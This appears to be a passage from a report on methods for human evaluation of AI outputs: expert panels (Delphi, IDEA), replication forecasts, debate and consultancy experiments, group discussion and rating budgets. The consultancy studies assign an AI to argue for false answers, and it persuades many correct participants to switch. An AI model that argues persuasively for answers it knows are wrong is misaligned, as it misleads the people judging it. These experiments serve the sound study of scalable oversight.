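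Discussion moved the beginners' estimates about five points further than the experienced participants' estimates. The beginners also became more confident, narrowing the gap between their lower and upper bounds, while the experienced participants' bounds hardly changed. The beginners' gain in accuracy came entirely from claims that the replicators had tested on existing data, where their accuracy rose from 54% to 69%. On the same claims, the experienced groups' accuracy fell from 65% to 54%. With only 13 such claims, either change could be due to chance. The study's explanation, which it offers as speculative, is that beginners may benefit more from discussion because each of them knows less to begin with.

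The forecasts may have been poor because the task was unusually hard. The pandemic changed quickly, so a sound finding about social distancing in April 2020 might fail a later test because people's behaviour had changed.

### The results from SCORE

Both studies used the platform that repliCATS built for SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. SCORE also asked repliCATS and a second team, Replication Markets, to forecast 3,000 published papers from across the social sciences. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 new replications.

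| | repliCATS (IDEA groups) | Replication Markets |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, median and range | 68% (59–78%) | 73% (68–76%) |
| Area under the curve, median and range | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) |

The gap between 68% and 73% is two papers out of 37. Both teams could pick out sound findings better than chance, but the results for IDEA are well below the 84% and 0.94 of the validation study. The ranges probably reflect different ways of combining the same judgements, since the dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes 38 aggregation methods. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures of 76% and 78%, the best results for the two approaches. Picking the best of many formulas after seeing the outcomes produces a flattering figure, and in practice organisers have to choose a formula beforehand.

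The programme's reference standard depends on the definition of a successful replication, so the same forecast can be right under one definition and wrong under another. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied thirteen definitions to the same body of work, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The usual definition, a significant effect in the same direction, gave 49% for 164 papers.

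It's unclear how far these findings carry over to AI outputs. Raters of research papers have useful clues, such as sample size and effect size, and Wintle and colleagues found that more accurate participants cited effect size more often. A chatbot's answer offers fewer clues, but raters can often look up a fact such as a dose during the first round, which they can't do for the result of an experiment that hasn't happened. Rounds should help most when one rater has found something the others can verify.

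### Delphi panels as a reference standard for AI

Evaluators of AI have mostly used Delphi to write reference answers for scoring the AI's answers. For *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care* (Sblendorio, Dentamaro and colleagues, 2026), a panel of five experts in nursing science, clinical practice and health informatics agreed on answers to 32 prompts about the care of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. The wider team spent six months developing the prompts and answers. The researchers then gave the prompts to 17 language models available in March 2025.

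Five experts independently scored the models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. They used a seven-point scale for most of the 27 criteria, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.759 per model. The panel also settled on consensus scores. A model failed the first stage if its average score on six safety criteria was below 6 or its score on any one of them was below 5. Eleven of the 17 models failed.

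This alpha is high compared with the three psychiatrists' agreement on chatbot replies, but these scorers had a shared set of answers to compare against. Which models passed also depended heavily on how strict the panel was. GPT-4o passed with an average of 6.10, and Llama 3.3 failed with 5.80. Scoring everything a quarter of a point lower would have failed GPT-4o, and scoring everything a quarter of a point higher would have passed Llama.

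Some of the 32 answers hardly needed a panel. One prompt asked whether nurses should use a filter when giving infliximab, a drug for bowel disease, by drip. The manufacturer requires a filter, so anyone could check that o1-mini was wrong to advise against one. Another asked how many nurses a ward needs under an official formula. A panel contributes most where there is little published evidence, as with a prompt about treating pyoderma gangrenosum, a rare skin disease, but those answers are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

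The panel's choices about what to include affect a model's score even when the panel is right. For a patient reacting badly to an infusion, the panel listed 19 standard nursing diagnoses in order of priority. Gemini 2.0 Pro named eight of them and nothing incorrect, which gave it perfect precision, a recall of 0.42 and an F1 of 0.59. The panel considered only nine of the 19 to be immediate priorities. A model that named exactly those nine would have had an F1 of just 0.64, because the standard also includes advice about monitoring and long-term education. Sblendorio and colleagues partly made up for this by separately measuring how closely the models matched the panel's order of priority.

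Researchers can also reuse consensus statements that panels wrote for other purposes. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the questions behind six published statements on subjects such as insomnia and concussion. Two of the statements came from Delphi studies and one from a modified Delphi. Gemini reached the same conclusion as the panels on 95% of the items. The researchers allowed it to use only public sources from before each panel met, but it could have seen the published statements in training. They therefore put 20 of the insomnia questions to six new clinicians, and Gemini's answers again agreed in direction with theirs 95% of the time. These results show that the model can reproduce experts' conclusions, but not whether those conclusions are right.

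More often, Delphi panels write guidelines for evaluating AI and don't judge outputs themselves. CHART, the reporting guideline that Sblendorio and colleagues followed, came from a Delphi process about what studies of health chatbots should disclose. A panel's agreement is enough to set a common convention for reporting, but agreement on a dose doesn't make the dose correct. An evaluation that follows a "Delphi-based" guideline therefore doesn't necessarily have a reference standard that any panel has checked.

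### Objections and replies

Critics of Delphi argue that it rewards agreement over accuracy and detail. Speed and Metwally warn that answers can drift towards an average or a bland general statement and lose the conditions that made each expert's view useful. For example, "two tablets for healthy kidneys, one for weak kidneys" could become a lukewarm rating of "two tablets". They also note that facilitators influence the result through how they summarise comments.

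Defenders can reply that this is an argument against requiring consensus, and that IDEA and the European version of Delphi don't require it. Organisers can also publish the spread of the final estimates and pass on comments word for word. Speed and Metwally propose sorting results by the experts' reasons as well as their ratings. Under their scheme, experts who disagree about the two tablets but accept the same rule about kidneys have reached a "conditional consensus". But one facilitator classified all the reasons in their study, so the sorting depended heavily on that person's judgement.

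None of these changes guarantees that a group will be right. When researchers judged AI-written proposals in a study by Baig and colleagues, discussion in pairs didn't increase their agreement with others who hadn't heard the discussion. Organisers can test whether discussion helps on their own task by planting errors in the AI outputs and comparing estimates made before and after discussion.

Dropout is a particular problem for Delphi, since the rounds may be weeks apart. Speed and Metwally cite reports of studies that lost more than 90% of their panel. Dropout can also increase agreement without anyone changing their mind. If six of ten raters accept an answer, agreement is 60%. If two of the four dissenters get tired of being outnumbered and leave, it rises to 75%, which may pass the threshold for consensus. Organisers can detect this by comparing the first-round answers of the people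 who left with those of the people who stayed.

Hanea and colleagues recommend recruiting a few more experts than necessary. They consider four to ten a practical panel size, because a single outlier can sway a smaller panel and a larger one is hard to manage in discussion. Holding both rounds in one session also helps. Speed and Metwally use panels of six senior experts for only one round, arguing that the sixth expert raised no new themes. A single round reduces the burden, but experts lose the chance to revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons.

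The last objection is time. At 30 minutes per claim, a group of five spends 2.5 person-hours on each claim, not counting the facilitator's time. An AI-written report with 40 claims would take 100 person-hours. Hanea and colleagues report advice that 20 questions a day is a reasonable load, so the group would need two days for the report.

Fraser and colleagues reply that the procedure can handle large volumes, since repliCATS assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months with 550 people. It did so partly by moving groups online, where participants in distant time zones could only leave comments for one another over several days. This made it easier to take part but reduced the live discussion that distinguishes IDEA from Delphi. It would take less work to collect private first-round judgements on every claim and hold a discussion only where they conflict. This would catch the wrong dose in the example,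 because E's 20% stands out from the rest, but it would miss any error that all five raters overlooked.

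## Debate before the judges and discussion among them

A second AI system that argues against the answer may reveal an error that all the raters missed, for example by pointing out that the leaflet gives a lower dose for patients with weak kidneys. The raters would then at least know what to look up.

Researchers have tested three ways of informing raters who know too little to judge an answer alone. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, and the rater can usually ask it questions. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. In live discussion, the raters talk to one another before giving their final judgements.

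Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The method depends on lying convincingly being harder than refuting a lie. The first experiments gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

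### Ten scientific topics and 507 people

Carro and colleagues tested both methods on 507 people recruited online. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each participant first picked one of two general beliefs, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. About half picked the correct one.

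Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one case, they had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then lost interest. Participants next read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. In a debate, two copies of the model each made three arguments of up to 100 words. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned statement, which could be true or false, and answered the participant's questions. Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

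Three groups read a debate and then answered the same question again. Two of these groups then had a discussion, but the table shows their answers from before it. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

| | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
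| Debate only | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, later a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
| Debate, later a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |

The paper's main result is a statistically significant rise in one debate group's accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%. However, that group started unusually low, which left more room for improvement. In all three debate groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, about ten points instead of sixteen.

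The last two columns are better evidence for debate than the final scores, because they don't depend on how many people started out right. The consultant talked 44% of the people who were right out of their answer and corrected 41% of those who were wrong. In the group that only read a debate, 11% of the people who were right changed to the wrong answer, and 35% of those who were wrong changed to the right one. The gap in final accuracy between this group (57.6% of 92 people) and the consultancy group (48.8% of 80) could be due to chance.

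Consultancy, in which people heard only one side, also raised their confidence more than debate did. Confidence rose from 57 to 73 with consultancy and from 58 to 68 with debate, but the answers people gave after consultancy were no more accurate.

In the group that only read a debate, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with the wrong general belief, so they were still wrong more often than right. Among people with the right general belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

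The rules of the debates may also have made the false side easier to beat. Whichever model defended a false statement had to defend the false general belief too. In the debate about supersonic flights, one copy of Claude cited Concorde and the other had to argue that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, which anyone who has heard of Concorde can see is wrong. A chatbot defending its advice to take twice the safe dose of a drug would not have to deny anything so well known. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have domain experts check them.

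Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people scored almost the same on the question that the models had debated. But the score on related questions could plausibly be anywhere from 15 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than on debated ones, and 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing.

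### Whether voting improves on debate

Carro and colleagues rank voting first among the ways of using several people's judgements. They constructed the votes after the experiment by sorting 216 participants into 72 groups of three, whose members had all read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident participants raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

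The gain of 19 points overstates the benefit of voting. The same 216 people also improved by 13 points as individuals, since 43 of them corrected a wrong answer and 15 abandoned a right one. Voting gained more partly because it started from a lower accuracy. When people are usually wrong, their majority vote is less accurate than they are individually.

A fairer test is how much voting added after everyone had read the debate. Carro and colleagues report that individuals in the debate and discussion experiments were correct 61.3% of the time at that stage. They don't say whether these were exactly the people whose votes they combined, but if the voters were about as accurate, voting added roughly one percentage point. A majority vote of three independent raters with that accuracy would have been correct 67% of the time. The shortfall could be due to chance, since the margin of error for 72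 groups is about 11 points, or people who read the same debate may have been misled by the same arguments.

Before discussing the debate with others, people in the discussion groups were already 63.0% correct individually. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reading the debate. Weighting votes by confidence may have helped a little, but its lead over plain voting was only two groups out of 72.

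After a debate, people's confidence gave some indication of whether their answers were right, but even very confident people were wrong about a quarter of the time. Answers with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74.0% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to only 75.0%, and just 27.6% of the answers met it.

### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studies debate and consultancy about COVID-19, which many people have strong feelings about. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. They judged claims, for example about how well different kinds of masks work, from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued over three rounds and cited sources, and participants could question it. The study includes 448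 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy.

| | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People with mainstream views | 63.4% → 56.0% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptics | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Brier score of final answers | 0.335 | 0.231 |

Debate raised the scores of both sceptics and people with mainstream views by about seven points. Consultancy made people with mainstream views do worse. They gave up a right answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% in debate. Sceptics improved under both methods, and their final scores did not differ significantly between the two.

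People were too confident after both consultancy and debate. Their Brier score after consultancy was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, and their score after debate was only slightly better than 0.25.

Consultancy has a built-in handicap in these experiments. The researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas a real AI system usually argues for the answer it considers right. The figures that Rahman and colleagues give allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Participants ended up with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended it, and in 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one. If they reacted in the same way to a consultant that was right three quarters of the time, they would be right in

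0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%

of sessions, slightly more than the 70.1% for debate. On this estimate, debate stops being better once the consultant is right about 70% of the time. People might trust a more reliable consultant more, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch.

### AI advisers that are usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people whose AI adviser was right three quarters of the time. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants knew the AI was usually but not always right, so they had a reason to believe its answer before they checked anything.

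In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. After making a guess, participants questioned a chatbot and answered again. Half of them first read arguments that the AI had written for both answers, in effect a one-round debate.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Participants before using the AI | 55% |
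| After questioning the AI | 69% |
| After reading arguments for both answers and questioning the AI | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

The arguments had no significant overall benefit, and neither group of participants did better than the AI alone. The arguments did help on questions the AI had got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Overall, the arguments made people's stated probabilities less accurate, because people who heard both sides trusted the AI less and the AI was usually right. An evaluator whose main concern is catching the AI's rare errors might accept that loss of accuracy.

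In the second study, people had more time and could check GPT-4's answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

The list of suggested questions didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Domain experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have helped.

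Freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Offering the second wave of participants a bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's reasoning. For example, a rater who confirms that an antibiotic treats bladder infections may become surer of the whole answer, including the wrong dose.

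Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more than those of the people who saw the answers, which clustered near 75%, the score they would have got by accepting every answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. This suggests that seeing the answers helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, but the group of ten was too small to establish this, and its members were not randomly assigned.

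Confirmation bias may not be the only reason people grew more confident in wrong answers. GPT-4 may have erred on questions where the easiest web pages to find are also misleading. If so, web research would have misled even people who had never seen its answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign many more people to work without the AI's answer, then compare them with people who saw it on the questions the AI got wrong.

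The problem affects most evaluations of AI outputs, because a rater who reads an answer is already reading one side's case for it. In the second study, recording a first guess did not protect people from this influence. Organisers could have some raters research the question before they see the AI's answer, or ask a second AI system to make the best case against that answer.

### Discussion after a debate

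In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 127 of the people who had read a debate then discussed it in online chat rooms. Each room had two to four participants and a neutral coordinator, who encouraged everyone to contribute and ended the session after three to ten minutes. Participants did not have to agree, and each answered once more afterwards.

Accuracy barely changed after the discussions, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Six people corrected a wrong answer and seven abandoned a right one. But average confidence rose from 66 to 71, so organisers who used confidence to decide which judgements to recheck would miss more errors after a discussion than before it.

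Participants had little to tell one another because everyone in a room had read the same debate, and none of them was an expert or could look anything up. In the earlier example of five raters judging a dose, discussion helped because one rater had found the leaflet.

Another 105 people discussed the question with two AI models, each defending one of the two statements. This format was more like a second debate than a discussion among equals. Participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant, and their confidence rose from 71 to 76.

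### When discussion helps

Discussion works best when someone who has the right answer can prove it to the others. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (2021), Mercier and Claidière report an experiment with 1,958 visitors to science festivals in 11 French towns. The visitors, in groups averaging about 60, thought about a problem alone for five minutes and then discussed it with their neighbours.

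In one problem, a sweet and a baguette cost €1.10 together, and the baguette costs €1 more than the sweet. The sweet costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the baguette €1.10 and the total €1.20. Anyone who sees this can convince a neighbour in a few seconds. On logical and mathematical problems like this, discussion improved both individual answers and the groups' majority votes. In an earlier experiment that Mercier and Claidière describe, the majority was right in three of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 after it.

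Discussion improved individual answers to factual questions, such as the number of goals scored at the 2010 World Cup. It improved the groups' averages in some cases and made no difference in others. People can compare what they remember, even though they can't prove the number of goals to one another.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) found a larger benefit for such questions. At a public event, 5,180 people estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. In groups of five, they then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

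The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. A second chance to answer can't explain this, because estimates for the four questions that nobody discussed improved by less than 3%. The discussions also reduced shared errors, which averaging alone doesn't remove. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said that they had mainly exchanged arguments rather than averaged their numbers or followed the most confident person.

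The benefit depended on having several groups. The answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of their members' first estimates, so an evaluation with a single panel of five might gain little from discussion. Discussion brought estimates within each group closer together but pushed those of different groups further apart, so more of the groups' errors cancelled out. The average of five people's final estimates, each from a different group, tended to be more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first estimates. For AI evaluation, this suggests putting 20 raters into four separate discussions instead of one large meeting.

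These results concern numerical estimates, where each person can contribute a piece of knowledge. When a group estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower, one person might recall the height of a nearby building and another how that building compares with the tower. Verdicts on an AI answer may benefit in the same way if raters have different knowledge or have checked different sources. In the discussions after the debates on scientific topics, participants neither had different knowledge nor had checked different sources.

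### Conformity and forced consensus

A group that has to agree may settle on the majority's view whether or not it is right. The groups at the public event had to reach a consensus and still did well, but averaging the private estimates people gave afterwards was generally even more accurate than averaging the groups' agreed answers. This supports asking for a private judgement after a discussion, as procedures with anonymous rounds do.

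Language models acting as judges conformed to the majority much more clearly when they had to agree. Carro and colleagues formed panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to start with the right general belief and some with the wrong one. When the panel didn't need a consensus, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When it did need one, 54% of judges in the minority and 5% of those in the majority changed their answer, and overall accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell most, from 92.6% to 81.9%, on panels where most judges had started with the right belief. The researchers did not test forced consensus on people.

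Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) adapted the experiment with groups of five to language models, and similarly found that groups of three different models gained from discussion while groups of identical copies did not. All the participants were models, so the study is not evidence about human raters, but it fits the idea that discussion helps only when members know different things or make different mistakes.

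### Turning discussions into guidelines

Discussing every item takes a lot of time, but raters can use a few discussions to write guidelines for everyone who rates later. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested this with crowd workers who rated how similar two words are and how toxic online comments are. None of the material came from AI systems, but the method would work the same way for AI answers.

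Instead of a single score, each rater marks the range of scores that seem acceptable. This helps to separate two reasons why ratings vary:

- If raters mark wide ranges, they find the item unclear, and organisers should add context, such as the comment that a reply was answering.
- If raters mark narrow ranges in different places, each is fairly sure but they disagree, and a discussion may help.

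In the discussions, two or three people saw one another's ranges, explained them in a live chat and agreed on a guideline for similar cases. Such a guideline can settle many disputed items, whereas adjudication settles them one at a time. One guideline was to count opposites such as light and dark as similar words, and another was to treat statements about policies rather than people as not toxic. Chen and Zhang removed duplicates and gave the remaining guidelines, six for words and five for comments, to new raters.

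| Measure added | Items | Effect on word similarity | Effect on toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines from discussions | The 10% with most disagreement | Disagreement fell by 22.2% | Disagreement fell by 11.2% |
| Guidelines from discussions | All items | No significant change | No significant change |
| Context | The 10% that were least clear | Ranges narrowed by 21.4% | Ranges narrowed by 25.7% |
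| Context | All items | Ranges narrowed, disagreement rose by 2.1% | Ranges narrowed, disagreement rose by 3.5% |

The rises in disagreement were not significant by the standard that the researchers had set.

With 50 items per task, the most disputed 10% are only five items. Disagreement on them would probably have fallen somewhat even without guidelines, because selecting the most disputed items includes some that were highly disputed by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since adding context to the same items did not significantly reduce disagreement.

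The guidelines probably had no overall benefit because most of them were narrow. A rule about opposites doesn't help with "tiger" and "feline", and a rule that "condescending" comments are toxic leaves raters to decide what is condescending. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines even made raters mark wider ranges, perhaps by drawing attention to meanings they hadn't considered. Chen and Zhang therefore suggest discussing only the most disputed items and adding missing context first, since people who lack the same facts can't resolve much by discussing an item.

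They measured agreement but not whether the new ratings were better. This matters little for word similarity, where raters can reasonably adopt either convention about opposites, but it matters a great deal for medical answers. Two lay raters might agree on the guideline "the usual adult dose is acceptable unless the patient asks about side effects", and everyone who followed it would then accept answers that give the wrong dose for a patient with weak kidneys. A pharmacist should check such a guideline before other raters use it.

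## What judgements cost and how to spend a budget

A pharmacist can check a guideline for raters in about an hour, but she would need weeks to check thousands of chatbot answers herself. Organisers with a limited budget have to decide who judges what, and how many times.

### What organisers pay for

Organisers have to find suitable raters, check their credentials and train them, but only once per rater. Bologna and colleagues hired their six physicians through Upwork, a freelancing site, after two pilot studies in which candidates had to explain any large disagreements with the others. The more judgements each rater makes, the less this work adds to each one. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues trained for 90 minutes and then scored 360 responses each, so training added 15 seconds per response. If each had scored only 20 responses, it would have added four and a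 half minutes.

Each new item also adds costs, because someone has to write and check the prompt and sometimes a reference answer or rubric. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing whether language models treat social groups fairly, starting with Iraq. The first reviewer of 25 groups of draft test items found that 24 needed correction. The second reviewer had to do the whole review twice, because the original review form let him accept a group of items while marking it as faulty. Finding such faults before rating starts is still cheaper, since a faulty prompt wastes every rating of the responses to it.

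The remaining cost is paying people for the time they spend on first ratings, repeated ratings, discussion and adjudication. Discussions often need a moderator too. Some of the chats that Carro and colleagues held after debates lasted ten minutes and involved three participants and a coordinator, so each took 40 minutes of people's time in total. Adjudication can be cheaper than having a third rater judge every item. If two raters agree on 80% of items and a third judges only the rest, organisers pay for an average of 2.2 ratings per item instead of 3.

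### Times and prices

| What the rater judges | Time, where known | Price per judgement, where known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news headline and opening sentence (lay rater) | – | $0.09 | Allen and colleagues |
| An AI response, for fairness | 2.4 minutes (planned) | – | Alseelawi and Aljumaily |
| A whole medical answer (physician) | 4.0 minutes | $1.66 | Bologna and colleagues |
| Up to six sentences of a medical answer (physician) | 7.7 minutes | $3.19 | Bologna and colleagues |
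| One criticism of a research paper (scientist) | About 9.5 minutes | – | Kim and colleagues |
| An AI's answer to a hard question, with web research (freelancer) | About 20 minutes | – | Recchia and colleagues |
| Whether a research finding will replicate (member of an IDEA group) | About 30 minutes | – | Wintle and colleagues |
| Two versions of a professional's work (expert in the occupation) | 109 minutes | $86 (estimate) | Patwardhan and colleagues |
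| AI proofs (mathematician) | Two days for 30 referees and 39 solutions | – | Abouzaid and colleagues |

The physicians were paid $25 an hour. Rating an answer as a whole took 239.3 seconds, which costs 239.3 / 3,600 × $25 = $1.66, and rating it sentence by sentence took 459.8 seconds, which costs $3.19. With three physicians per answer, the totals are about $4.99 for whole-answer rating and $9.58 for sentence rating. These figures leave out recruitment, the pilots and the researchers' own time.

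If rating three sentences instead of six halved the time, the cost of a sentence-level judgement would fall to about $1.60. But Bologna and colleagues calculated this saving by discarding half of the sentence ratings, and did not time physicians who rated only three. A physician has to read the question and the answer however many sentences she rates. If that takes a minute, rating three sentences would take about 260 seconds, including the reading, and cost $1.80, slightly more than a whole-answer rating.

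The $86 for a GDPval comparison is an estimate based on median wages, which Patwardhan and colleagues say are probably too low for such experienced people. At that price, evaluating one model with nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total, would cost about $170,000. The true cost may differ because the 109 minutes is for an expert's first grading of a task, and later comparisons on the same task may have been quicker.

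Reviewing and redoing a model's work can also use up most of the time it saves. GPT-5 produced GDPval deliverables about 90 times faster than professionals. But Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that a professional who reviewed each deliverable and redid the 61% that didn't beat the human version would finish only 1.12 times faster than by working alone. With GPT-4o, which won far less often, the professional would be slower than without it.

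For *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to have two people judge each of 7,200 responses from 12 models. At an assumed 25 judgements an hour, these 14,400 judgements would take 576 rater-hours. At about 15 an hour, the pace of the physicians who rated whole medical answers, they would take 960. Under the plan, the 576 hours could be reduced to 490 by collecting two responses instead of three for some prompts, then to 432 by checking a smaller sample of another type of response, and then to 360 by testing ten models. They intend to fix the budget first and reduce the number of judgements to fit.

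### More items or more ratings per item

Suppose organisers can afford 600 ratings of a chatbot's answers. They could have 600 answers rated once each or 200 answers rated three times each. If they want to know the chatbot's average quality, the first option is usually better.

A rating differs from the chatbot's true average for two reasons. Some answers are better than others, and raters differ about the same answer. Let V(item) be the variance in quality between answers and V(rating) the variance between ratings of the same answer. With N answers, K ratings of each and a fresh rater every time, the variance of the chatbot's mean score is

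V(item)/N + V(rating)/(NK)

The budget fixes the total number of ratings, NK, so the second term is the same however organisers divide the ratings. The first term shrinks as N grows, so one rating per answer is best. Rating a new answer adds a new sample of the chatbot's work as well as another rater's opinion, while rating an old answer again adds only the opinion.

This holds even if raters are noisier than the answers are varied. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100) and ratings of the same answer with one of 15 points (a variance of 225). The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the mean, is then:

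| Ratings per answer | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.74 points |
| 3 | 200 | 0.94 points |
| 6 | 100 | 1.17 points |

Organisers who insist on three ratings per answer would need about 970 ratings to match the precision of 600 single ones.

The calculation changes if new items are expensive. If preparing an item costs c times as much as a rating, the best number of ratings per item is

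K = √(c × V(rating) / V(item))

For example, a physician might have to write a rubric for each question, which uses as much of the budget as four ratings. With the variances above, the best K is √(4 × 2.25) = 3.

Single ratings also can't be used to measure agreement between raters. Organisers can measure it by using 500 answers and having 100 of them rated twice, which in the example raises the standard error only from 0.74 to 0.78 points. Single ratings are also a poor way to approve individual answers, because an answer with a wrong dose will be approved if its only rater misses the error.

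### When a few raters do all the work

The formula assumes a fresh rater for every rating, but most expert evaluations use the same few people throughout. If one of them is always strict, that error doesn't average out over more answers. With R raters who share the work equally, the variance becomes

V(item)/N + V(severity)/R + V(noise)/(NK)

V(severity) is the variance in how strict the raters are, and V(noise) covers the other differences between their ratings. Suppose the 225 in the example consists of 81 for severity and 144 for noise. If three raters share 600 single ratings, the severity term is 81 / 3 = 27, and the standard error rises from 0.74 to 5.2 points. It stays almost the same if the number of answers doubles, or if all three raters score each of 200 answers. With 30 raters, it falls to 1.8 points. Organisers who need an accurate average score should therefore hire more raters,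 even though each one adds recruitment and training costs.

If the aim is to compare two chatbots, a cheaper solution is to have the same raters judge both. Suppose each chatbot gets 600 ratings. With a separate panel of three raters for each chatbot, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 7.4 points. If the same three raters judge both chatbots, with the answers divided among them in the same way, differences in strictness cancel out and the standard error is 0.9 points. This works only if each rater is equally strict with both chatbots, which fails if, for example, a rater dislikes long answers and one chatbot is more concise.

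Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested these choices on machine translation. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, with three translators rating each document, and simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. They measured how often a repeated study put translation systems in the same order wherever the first study had found a significant difference. Rating each translated document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

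Having the same translator judge every system's version of a document made an even clearer difference. For English-to-German translations, it roughly doubled stability compared with assigning versions without this rule. Adjusting each translator's scores to a common average and spread also helped, especially when different translators judged the versions of a document. This adjustment can go wrong if one translator happens to receive the worst translations, because their low scores then look like strictness.

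Dividing the work equally among translators gave more stable rankings for German, but giving a few translators most of the work worked better for Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to translators who disagreed about single documents but largely agreed on the overall ranking. When that happens, more of the noise averages out if each translator sees more documents. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training.

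### When many ratings per item are worthwhile

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) appears to contradict this advice. Homan, Korn and colleagues found that as many as 100 ratings per item can be the best use of a fixed budget. They simulated ratings that resembled real datasets, such as people's judgements of how toxic online comments are. They then tested how much data it took to tell a simulated model that responded exactly as people do from one that was slightly off.

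The difference comes from what they measured. Riley and colleagues wanted each system's average quality, so errors in single ratings could cancel out across documents. In the main tests by Homan and colleagues, a model predicted the ratings of each comment and was scored by the average distance between its mean response and people's mean rating. A distance is never negative, so a prediction that is too high on one comment can't cancel one that is too low on another.

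Suppose people's ratings of a comment vary with a standard deviation of one point, and the models' responses vary just as much. If these are normally distributed, the average distances are:

| Human ratings and model responses per comment | Perfect model | Model that is 0.3 points too high on every comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

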